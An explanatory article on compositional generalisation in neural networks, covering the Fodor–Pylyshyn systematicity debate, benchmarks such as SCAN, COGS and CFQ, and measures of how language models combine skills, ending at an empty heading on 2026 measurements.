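# Compositional generalisation and the learning of skill combinations in neural networks

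## What it means to generalise by combining skills

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve a problem that needs a combination of skills that never appeared together in training. For example, someone who has learned separately to reverse a word and to delete its last letter can usually do one after the other when asked. Researchers ask whether artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical connections between simple units, can do the same, and what kind of training they need. The question began in the 1980s as a dispute about the human mind. It now concerns language models too, because people ask them to combine skills in ways for which nobody prepared examples.

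Here, a *skill* is a reusable operation that a researcher can test on its own, such as reversing a string of letters or recalling a fact. *Composition* means using the output of one skill as the input of another, or using several skills together to produce a single output, such as a proof in verse. *Composition depth* is the number of skills a model must apply in sequence to solve a problem.

The skills "reverse" and "drop the last letter" can be applied to the string "abc" in two orders. Reversing first gives "cba" and then "cb", while dropping the last letter first gives "ab" and then "ba". Because the order changes the answer, a model that knows both skills can still fail by applying them in the wrong order or by getting the intermediate string wrong. In general, a problem starts from a string x₀ and applies functions f₁ to f_D in turn, so that xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) and the answer is x_D. The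 number of applications, D, is the depth, which is 2 for both orders above. An atomic task applies one skill once (D = 1), and a composed task joins several applications.

Experimenters like these toy tasks because a short program can compute the right answer to any chain, and because they can control exactly what the training data contains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a library of 21 string functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24, and its prompts give the function names and the input string but not the definitions, so the model must already have learned what each name stands for. However, reversing a string twice gives back the original, so a model that ignored both instructions would still answer correctly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* therefore keeps a problem only if every function in the chain changes the final answer.

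### Why training cannot list every combination

Suppose a model has 100 skills and a problem calls for four of them. Leaving order aside, the number of different sets of four is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225.

There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four skills from 100, so a million training examples, each with a different set of four, would not cover almost three quarters of the sets. If order matters, as it does for "abc", there are 24 times as many combinations, about 94 million. Choosing five of the same 100 skills instead of four gives 75,287,520 sets, even without order.

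With repeats allowed, N skills yield N^D ordered chains of depth D. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that no one can train a system from scratch on each of exponentially many composed tasks, so it has to learn the basic skills and then learn how to join them. The 21 string functions form 441 ordered pairs, and the initial training data in *Compositional Self-Improvement* cover all of them with 200,000 two-function chains, or roughly 450 examples a pair. At depth four there are 194,481 possible chains, so 200,000 examples would provide about one for each. At depth five there are more than four million. Only experiments can show how many combinations training has to include before a model can handle the rest.

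### The networks and their training

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use information from others. When a transformer reverses "abc", for example, the computation that produces the first output letter has to retrieve the "c". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare this retrieval to a conventional computer looking up an address in memory, and think it enables transformers to recombine what they have learned.

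Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on requests paired with example answers, such as a request to reverse "abc" paired with "cba". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training rewards the correct ones, which makes similar attempts more likely. One stage may contain a combination of skills that another lacks, so a claim that a model "never trained" on something needs checking against every stage.

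A model can answer at once, or it can first write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. In the running example, the model would write "cba" first and then need only one more skill, applied to visible text, to reach "cb". If it answers at once, the network has to form some internal equivalent of "cba" and use it later in the same pass through its layers, unless it has learned "reverse, then drop" as a single operation. A *circuit* is the part of a network's weights and activations (the momentary values of its units) that carries out an identifiable computation, such as fetching letters in reverse order.

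### Four different demands

An in-distribution test draws its problems in the same way as the training problems. The problems in an out-of-distribution test differ systematically from the training problems, but the kinds of difference vary widely. Suppose a model was trained on "reverse" alone, "drop the last letter" alone, and "reverse, then drop", each on many strings. Here are four ways to test it.

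| Demand | Test problem | Answer | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input to a known combination | reverse, then drop, on "kite" | "eti" | the string |
| New combination of the same size | drop, then reverse, on "abc" | "ba" | how the skills join |
| Longer combination | reverse, drop, reverse, on "abc" | "bc" | the depth |
| Skill never trained | move each letter one place on in the alphabet, on "abc" | "bcd" | the operation |

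Testing a model on new inputs to a combination it saw in training is an in-distribution test. A model can pass after learning "reverse, then drop" as a single operation, so passing is weak evidence of composition. Success can also come late in training, as in grokking, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is near perfect. The inputs themselves can fall outside the training range. The initial training in *Compositional Self-Improvement* uses strings of four to eight letters, while its deeper problems start from strings of four to ten, which makes them a little harder for a reason unrelated to depth.

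Compositional generalisation in the strict sense is success on a combination that was held out of training, although each of its parts was included. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* counts a test problem as out-of-distribution only when its pattern of composition is missing from both the SFT and the RL data. How new a combination has to be is debatable. For example, "drop, then reverse" may or may not count as new to a model that trained on "reverse, then drop". For its deeper problems, *Compositional Self-Improvement* cautiously puts every reordering of the same functions on the same side of the split between training and test. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models train on two skills in isolation, and no training example needs both.

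Length generalisation means successfully combining skills over more steps than any training problem needed. With more steps, an early mistake can affect more of the later work. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems that chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The model gets SFT on two-part problems and then RL on problems of three to five parts. If it afterwards solves a five-part problem, that problem is longer than the worked examples in SFT but no longer than the problems in RL, so this hardly counts as length generalisation.

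Moving letters along the alphabet requires a new skill. No sequence of reversing and dropping can turn "abc" into "bcd", because neither operation introduces a new letter. A model that fails this test may still be good at composing. Whether a task requires a new skill depends on which skills are already in the library. Dropping the first letter, for example, does not, because it is equivalent to reversing, dropping the last letter and reversing again. *OMEGA* calls generalisation that requires new solution strategies "transformative", and distinguishes it from "compositional" generalisation and from "exploratory" generalisation, which concerns variants of a familiar problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applies the same division to programming tasks. After RL, its models could combine familiar skills, but their scores on qualitatively new problems stayed near zero, so an average over the two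 kinds of task would have been almost meaningless.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The research question goes back to a 1988 attack on connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind through neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought has systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. An English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". By contrast, a traveller with a phrase book can learn any page of it without the rest.

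A symbolic theory of mind can explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If a thought consists of parts for John, for loving and for the girl, together with rules for arranging them, then anyone who can build one of these thoughts has everything needed to build the other. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, a node that represents a whole proposition has no parts, so a designer can give a network the nodes for both thoughts or for only one. Because this architecture permits such gaps, they argued, it cannot explain why human minds do not seem to have them. They accepted that networks might implement a symbolic mind.

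Fodor and Pylyshyn chose to argue from systematicity for tactical reasons. An older argument started from productivity, the capacity to understand ever longer sentences without limit. Connectionists could deny that people have this capacity, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Swapping "John" and "the girl" does not make a sentence longer, so connectionists could not appeal to memory limits. Fodor and Pylyshyn also excluded vocabulary from their claim, because knowing the word "cat" does not tell anyone what a "deciduous conifer" is. Their argument therefore concerns new combinations of known parts at the same size, and does not address unlimited depth or untrained skills.

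### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, set out to show that a pattern of activity in a network can have constituents. The simplest network code for strings reserves one unit for each letter in each position. An "a" in first place and an "a" in third place are then unrelated units, much as if John the lover and John the beloved had nothing in common. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gives each letter a vector (a list of numbers, realised as a pattern of activity), which he calls a filler. Each position gets a vector of its own, called a role. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the one by every number in the other, and the code for the whole string is the sum of the bindings:

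"abc" → **a** ⊗ **r₁** + **b** ⊗ **r₂** + **c** ⊗ **r₃**

The three bindings are added together in the same units, but the letters can still be recovered. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the sum by **r₂** cancels the terms for **a** and **c** and returns **b** exactly. Recovery also works under the weaker condition that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but the operation is slightly less direct.

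In the running example, reversing "abc" exchanges **r₁** and **r₃**, which gives **c** ⊗ **r₁** + **b** ⊗ **r₂** + **a** ⊗ **r₃**. Dropping the last letter removes the **r₃** term and leaves the code for "cb". Neither step depends on which letters fill the roles, so a mechanism that carries them out for "abc" also works for "xyz". Smolensky shows that basic operations for building trees of symbols and taking them apart also correspond to linear operations on activity patterns. The code degrades gradually as the number of filled roles approaches the number of role units, because the role patterns become less distinct and the bindings start to interfere.

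Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, answered with a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of cognition, and one that needs processes sensitive to constituents to explain it merely implements a symbolic system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports two objections to the original argument. David Chalmers objected that it would make systematic thought impossible in brains, which are themselves neural networks. Kenneth Aizawa, among others, pointed out that a programmer can write a symbolic system that handles "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that such systems are possible, but note that they need an extra rule to exclude the second sentence, whereas handling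 both requires no extra rule.

A more pressing gap in the reply, for present-day networks, is that Smolensky designed his representation by hand. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, says that the learning rules of the time did not seem powerful enough for a network to discover representations of language by itself. He had shown that a network can hold recombinable parts, but left open whether training would ever produce them. Hadley, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, set out what would count as convincing evidence of learning. Weak systematicity is recognising a new sequence of familiar words. Strong systematicity requires handling a word in a grammatical position it never occupied in training, much as a network might have to apply "drop the last letter" as the second step in a chain after seeing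 it only as the first. SCAN, a later test built from made-up commands, made testing on held-out combinations a standard experiment.

The two camps still disagree, partly because they are answering different questions. Griffiths and colleagues hold that networks are now about as compositional as people when both are judged by the same empirical standards, and that people are less systematic than the symbolic ideal. They concede that small changes of wording can still disrupt a language model's performance, and that new architectures alone did not solve the problem. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the debate was never about behaviour. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table can handle this language perfectly, but it doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End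 Models* (2025) also interprets the 1988 argument as a claim about how minds represent things.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) makes the debate more tractable by splitting the challenge into two parts. The first is the claim that networks cannot reproduce compositional behaviour, and the second is the possibility that a network which does so is only implementing a symbolic system. Held-out combinations test the first directly, because a model cannot solve them by recalling memorised answers. The second is harder to test. A model could pass every such test whether or not it runs the same reversing circuit in each chain, so finding out requires examining the circuits.

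## Tests that hold out combinations of familiar parts

In a compositional test, experimenters choose a set of parts and rules for joining them, train a network on some of the combinations and test it on the rest. A low score on the held-out combinations could have another cause, such as a network too small for the task. Experimenters therefore also split the same problems at random, train a fresh copy of the network on one share and test it on the rest. If accuracy is high on the random split but low on the held-out combinations, the network can learn the task, and the new combinations cause the low score.

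### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. Each command has exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example:

"jump opposite left after walk around left" → LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

LTURN is a left turn. "Walk around left" means turning left and then walking, four times in a row. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, and "after" means doing the second half of the command first. The language has 13 words and six actions.

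Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the leading method in machine translation. On a random split, with 80% of the commands in training, the best configuration translated 99.8% of the remaining commands correctly. With only 4% in training, a network reached about 93%.

In the new-verb split, the networks were trained on "jump" only as a one-word command, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. They were then tested on translating commands such as "jump twice", and the best accuracy was 1.2%. When "turn left" was held out in the same way, the best accuracy was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the outputs. LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it in context, whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer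 to "jump". A system that had learned a general rule for "twice" would not have needed combined "jump" commands in its training, but these networks improved greatly when some were added. Adding 8 raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

In the length split, training contains every command that needs at most 22 actions, and the test commands need 24 to 48. The best accuracy was 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when the experimenters kept the network from stopping before the right length, so part of the failure came from stopping too early. The split also tests new combinations as well as greater length. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, point out that the limit of 22 removes some combinations from training altogether, and that these make up 80% of the test set.

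### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to natural language. In their dataset, a network translates an English sentence into a logical formula:

"A cat smiled" → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

The formula means that x₁ is a cat and the agent of the smiling event x₂. The 24,155 training examples leave 21 systematic gaps, and the test has 1,000 sentences for each gap. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog").

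Accuracy was 96–99% on new sentences of the same kinds as those in training. On the held-out cases, it averaged 35% for a transformer, and 32% and 16% for two recurrent networks. Accuracy also depended heavily on chance, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random starting point.

Eighteen of the 21 cases are lexical: they put a familiar word into a familiar sentence structure. The other three are structural. In one, a longer phrase is an object in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and a similar phrase is the subject in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest phrases three to twelve levels deep, after training on at most two levels. Accuracy on all three was zero or close to it. Giving the networks 100 training examples of each key word instead of one helped only with lexical cases. *Compositional Generalization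 Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates, so a model could get a respectable average over the 21 cases without building a new structure.

### CFQ and compound divergence

In SCAN and COGS, researchers decided by hand what to hold out. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted to measure how new the test combinations are. Their dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), pairs 239,357 English questions with queries to a database of facts. They call the individual rules that generate a question "atoms" and the ways these rules are combined "compounds". A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?", in which every atom is familiar.

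Suppose that compound k has a share pₖ of all compounds in the training set and a share qₖ in the test set, after a weighting that avoids counting overlapping compounds twice. The compound divergence is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

The compound divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if training and test have no compound in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. For example, if two compounds each make up half of the test and their training shares are 90% and 10%, the divergence is only about 0.04. If the training shares are 100% and 0%, it is about 0.46. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues use the same formula with both exponents set to 0.5 and keep the divergence at or below 0.02, so that unfamiliar parts cannot explain a failure.

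With a random split, where compound divergence is zero, three types of network answered 97.4% to 98.5% of the test questions correctly. At the highest divergence the researchers could reach, about 0.7, the same types scored between 14.9% and 18.9%, despite training on about 96,000 questions. Accuracy fell as divergence rose, and divergence predicted accuracy far better (R² between 0.81 and 0.88) than the difference in length between training and test examples did (R² between 0.11 and 0.22). Splitting SCAN in the same way reduced accuracy from almost 100% to between 1.1% and 6.1%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls as divergence rises for networks designed for compositional generalisation.

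Kim and Linzen object that a split that maximises divergence may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A score of zero on nested clauses identifies an ability that the network lacks, but a score of 18% on CFQ shows only that the network handles unfamiliar compounds poorly.

### Better training

Some of the early failures came from how researchers trained the networks. They commonly stop training once performance on a validation set (problems set aside for monitoring) no longer improves, a practice called early stopping. For COGS, that set contained the same kinds of sentences as training. Networks soon get almost all of those right, while their accuracy on held-out combinations may still be rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original COGS program and changed nothing else, the transformer's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Further adjustments,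 such as scaling the vectors that represent words and positions differently, raised it to 81%.

For SCAN's length split, Csordás and colleagues changed how a transformer represents word order. Standard transformers of the time numbered each position from the start, so a network could learn to stop at particular positions. Csordás and colleagues encoded the distance between words instead. They also used the same weights in every layer, because a network with separate weights has to relearn an operation for each layer that needs it. Their network reached 100% accuracy when training included sequences of up to 26 actions, but only 20% at the original limit of 22, which also removes whole combinations from training. On CFQ's highest-divergence splits, average accuracy rose only from 19% to 20%.

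These networks received no extra data and no information about the grammar, but they did benefit indirectly from the test set. COGS and SCAN came without a validation set of held-out combinations, so Csordás and colleagues studied their design choices on the test combinations. They acknowledge that this risks fitting a method to the test, and recommend that future datasets include a separate set of held-out combinations for development.

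### Least-to-most prompting

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used a prompt with worked examples to have an existing language model solve each problem in two stages, without further training. The model first breaks a command into simpler ones. For example, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". It then translates these in order, with its earlier answers still in the prompt, so each step adds only a little to an earlier result.

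With code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, this method solved 99.7% of the length split and about the same share of SCAN's other splits. Zhou and colleagues gave the model eight examples of how to break up commands and another 14 of how to translate them. They chose the 14 to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, so the model did not have to infer any of the language from data.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 translation examples but had no separate stage for breaking up the command, reached 16.2%, so knowing what the words mean was not enough. The gap is also evidence against the model having memorised SCAN from public web pages, because memorised answers should have helped with either prompt. The choice of model mattered too, since the older code-davinci-001 reached only 60.7% with the least-to-most prompts. The best model's few remaining errors came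 from joining parts incorrectly, such as treating "after" as "and".

SCAN's commands are easy to break up because each phrase means the same thing wherever it occurs, but in CFQ the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the question. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) therefore had the model work out each sentence's grammatical structure first, then chose worked examples whose structures matched parts of the sentence. They reached 95% on CFQ's highest-divergence splits and 99.2% on COGS. This took more assistance than SCAN required. They designed parsing steps by hand for each dataset, simplified the output formats, and drew worked examples from a pool of 1,000 for each CFQ split and 89 for COGS, in addition to a fixed set. However, 1,000 examples are only about 1% of CFQ's training data.

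### Meta-learning for compositionality

Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni (2023) applied it to composition in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had its own randomly generated miniature language, with a few example translations and some new instructions to translate. Because word meanings changed between episodes, the network had to work them out from the examples instead of relying on remembered translations.

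Lake and Baroni then gave people and the network the same unfamiliar language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, and "fep" triples the item before it, so "dax fep" means three red circles. "Kiki" swaps the items on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. The 25 participants saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and responded to 10 new instructions. Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for answers sampled from the most systematic of ten trained networks. When the correct output was longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5% for people and 77.8% for the network. The network made no mistakes when the researchers used its most probable answer to each instruction instead of sampling.

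The network also made some human-looking errors, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. These errors are not very surprising, because the researchers had included them in its training at about the rate people made them. Its perfect score is more informative, because the training episodes did not include the test language or any version of it with the words and colours reassigned.

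For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made new training episodes by shuffling the meanings of words within each dataset. The error rate on SCAN's new-verb split was then 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. On the 18 lexical cases in COGS, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and the three structural cases in COGS. Shuffling gave the network practice at using words in new places, but not at building longer outputs or unfamiliar sentence structures.

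| Held-out test | Best early result | Better training | Least-to-most prompting | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new verb | 1.2% | not reported | about 99.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, length (limit 22) | 20.8% | 20% | 99.7% | 0% |
| COGS | 35% | 81% | 99.2% | 99.1% lexical, 0% structural |
| CFQ, highest divergence | 18.9% | 20% | 95% | not reported |

### Was the model only prepared for the grammar?

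A researcher who knows SCAN's grammar can build that knowledge into a prompt, a training procedure or the design of a network. A high score may then reflect how well the preparation fitted the test, and be weak evidence of how the model would handle a language nobody had prepared it for. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) raises the related objection that many of the near-perfect results on SCAN and COGS depended on artificially enlarged training data or on drastic changes of architecture that nobody had shown to work at scale beyond such tests.

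The tests may also be at fault. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni's first experiments, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) repeats the criticism that the parts of a SCAN output depend very little on one another, so simple models can do well without composing in any interesting way. Low scores can mislead too. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental features of the formulas in COGS profoundly affect accuracy, although COGS is meant to test whether a model grasps the meaning of a sentence.

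Preparing a network for this kind of test does not by itself disqualify its success, provided that the held-out combinations are new. The meta-learning experiment offers the best support for this view. The network practised learning languages of a certain kind, then had to learn one that its training had left out. People also come to such a test prepared. Lake and Baroni suggest that children, too, may improve their ability to combine words through practice, though they don't claim that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

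This reply refutes the claim that a standard network cannot behave compositionally. As Lake and Baroni acknowledge, it does not show that the behaviour will extend to other kinds of problem. They say meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes overall, even if the individual instructions are new. The 100% error rates on length and structure fit that account well.

More recent systems still need preparation. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) presents MIRAGE, a system trained on random grammars and never on SCAN's commands. It reaches 99.59% on SCAN, but it receives a specification of SCAN's grammar at test time. In the same experiments, transformers trained directly on SCAN did well on the ordinary split but still failed on longer sequences and new templates, eight years after such failures were first reported.

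Even a perfect SCAN score would be hard to interpret for today's large language models, because the dataset has been public for years and may be in their pretraining text. Successors include *CompoST* (2025), which tests whether language models can interpret complex database questions from their parts, and Skill-Mix, which has them write short texts that combine randomly chosen skills. The older datasets are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares SFT with RL on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and a set of geography questions. Using several tests is sensible because tests that all claim to measure compositional generalisation have ranked the same models in different orders, as *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* notes. It proposes identifying the other variables that affect the scores and controlling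 for them when comparing models, instead of trying to remove everything except composition from the data.

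## What standard benchmark scores leave out

SCAN and COGS come with their own training data, so an experimenter knows which combinations a network was trained on. Most benchmarks for language models supply only a fixed set of questions, and the score is the share a model answers correctly. Nobody can list every combination of skills in the trillions of tokens used to train a modern model. The model may answer a question correctly by recalling the answer, applying a familiar combination of skills to new details, or combining skills in a new way, and all three count equally towards the score.

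Suppose 80 of 100 questions need skill combinations that were common in training and the other 20 need new ones. One model correctly answers all of the 80 and none of the 20, while another correctly answers 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. Both score 80%, but only the second can handle the new combinations. In general, if a share wᵢ of the questions is of type i and accuracy on that type is aᵢ, the score is Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ. Many different sets of accuracies give the same score, and the shares are usually unknown.

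### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case in a benchmark the company helped create. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. Working out a fix takes several skills, such as finding the right file and changing it without breaking anything else, but a model that has memorised the published fix can skip most of this work.

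OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the Django project, require a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

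The audit does not estimate how many points memory adds to a score, but a second fault it found roughly shows where memory matters. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws, often tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of these, which is about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all but these flawed problems would score about 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. Further gains would soon have had to come from the flawed problems, which are hard to pass without inside knowledge.

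OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Writing new questions and keeping them private prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the questions may still require only familiar combinations of skills. To find out whether the difficulty lies in combining skills, researchers have to test each skill separately as well as in combination.

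### The product baseline

One way to test how well a model combines skills is to predict its composed score from its component scores. A model that gets 90% on one skill and 80% on another should get both right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, if its errors on the two are independent. If it solves 60% of the problems that need both, it falls 12 percentage points short of the prediction.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that the prediction assumes the model is as likely to solve each part inside the composed problem as on its own, and that success on one part is independent of success on the other. Independence often fails because some questions have two easy parts and others have two hard ones. A model with component scores of 90% and 80% could get both parts right on 70% to 80% of the questions. A measured score of 60% on the composed problems could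 therefore mean a gap of anywhere from 10 to 20 points.

Component scores that count the best of several attempts are also unsuitable for this calculation. Suppose a model solves each part half the time and gets two tries. Given the parts separately, it solves each at least once with probability 0.75, so the product is 0.5625. To solve the composed problem, it must get both parts right in the same try. The probability of this is 0.25 for one try and 0.4375 for at least one success in two. The product is therefore 12.5 points higher than the composed score, even though the model joins the parts perfectly.

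### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2022, the compositionality gap. It is the share of composed questions that a model misses among those whose parts it answers correctly:

gap = 1 − (number with both parts and the whole correct) / (number with both parts correct)

If a model correctly answers both parts of 75 questions but gets only 45 of those questions right when the parts are joined, its gap is 30/75, or 40%. The measure compares the parts and the whole of each question, so it doesn't matter that some questions are harder than others. But chance errors can inflate the gap. A model with a 90% chance of getting each part right on every attempt will still miss 19% of the composed questions whose parts it got right earlier, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Testing each part several times reduces this problem.

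*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Press and colleagues gave GPT-3 models questions that required two facts about celebrities or other encyclopaedic subjects. The models consistently failed on questions whose parts they could answer. One question of this type is "What is the capital of the second largest country in Africa?", where the Democratic Republic of the Congo links the two facts.

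Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models and a wider range of tasks, such as giving the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" ("authentic", then "auténtico"). On a sample of four tasks, with Llama 3 models that had to answer at once, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement beyond 70 billion. GPT-4o, also answering at once, had a gap of 49%, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons before it answers. DeepSeek's models had gaps of 41% when answering at once and 31% when reasoning first.

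### Compositional GSM

By 2024 many models scored so well on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, that people commonly considered this level of mathematics mastered. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained its problems into 1,200 pairs, using the answer to the first problem as a number in the second, without making the mathematics harder. In one pair, the model has to work out that there are 6 female unicorns in Scotland, then use 6 cubic inches as the size of one locker to find the size of another.

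Most models scored lower on the pairs than the product of their accuracies on the two sets of problems. The shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large for cheap models as for expensive ones from the same family, although their GSM8K scores were similar. GPT-4o mini almost matched GPT-4o on GSM8K but fell well behind it on the pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, solved more than 80% of a set of competition problems but fewer than 60% of the grade-school pairs. Training the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on GSM8K at first improved both scores. Between 100 and 400 steps, the GSM8K score continued to rise while the score on pairs fell.

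Contamination is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores on linked problems, because most models did about equally well on the original problems and on versions with changed numbers. Hosseini and colleagues found two other causes. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem because another problem followed it. Many also got the first problem right and then got the second wrong. These models had little trouble with two unrelated problems in one prompt but did worse when one problem needed the answer to the other, which is the best evidence in the study that linking the problems was itself difficult.

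### AgentCoMa

Both problems in a GSM pair call for the same kind of reasoning. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead combines common sense with arithmetic. In one question, all electrical tools must go in a weatherproof cabinet, and the garage holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. To find how many items go in the cabinet, the model has to pick out the electrical ones and then add 1 + 3 + 1. Each question also has a version that tests only the common-sense choice and another that supplies the choice and tests only the arithmetic.

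Alazraki and colleagues found that median accuracy across 61 models was above 85% on each step but only 42% on the composed questions. On average, 16 models that they examined more closely got both steps right for 80% of questions and the composed question right for 51%, a difference of 29 points that they report as the gap. By Press's measure, these models missed at least 36% of the composed questions whose steps they could solve. People recruited online got 82.8% of the composed questions right and both steps right in 78.9% of cases, though different people answered the different versions.

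The same 16 models had almost no gap on two older tests, Bamboogle (factual questions) and MultiArith (arithmetic). All three tests let the models write out their reasoning, which probably explains why the factual questions caused less trouble here than in Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiment. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that mixed questions are rare in training data, and the wording of these questions was less predictable to the models. The length of the mixed questions can explain only part of their gap. When the researchers added the unneeded numbers to the common-sense step, Llama 3.3 70B's score on that step fell from 93.9% to 91.7%, while its score on the mixed questions was 73.3%.

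These results also make it possible to check the product baseline against the share of questions with both parts correct:

| Model and test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product | Both correct | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentCoMa | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AgentCoMa | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 76.0% | 84.8% | 64.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
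| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Bamboogle | 63.2% | 45.6% | 28.8% | 42.4% | 36.8% |

The product is almost exactly right on AgentCoMa, but on Bamboogle it is far too low for DeepSeek-R1 8B, which tends to get both facts right or both wrong. This model appears to compose 8 points better than expected under the product baseline, but more than 5 points worse under the direct count.

### Measurements from 2026

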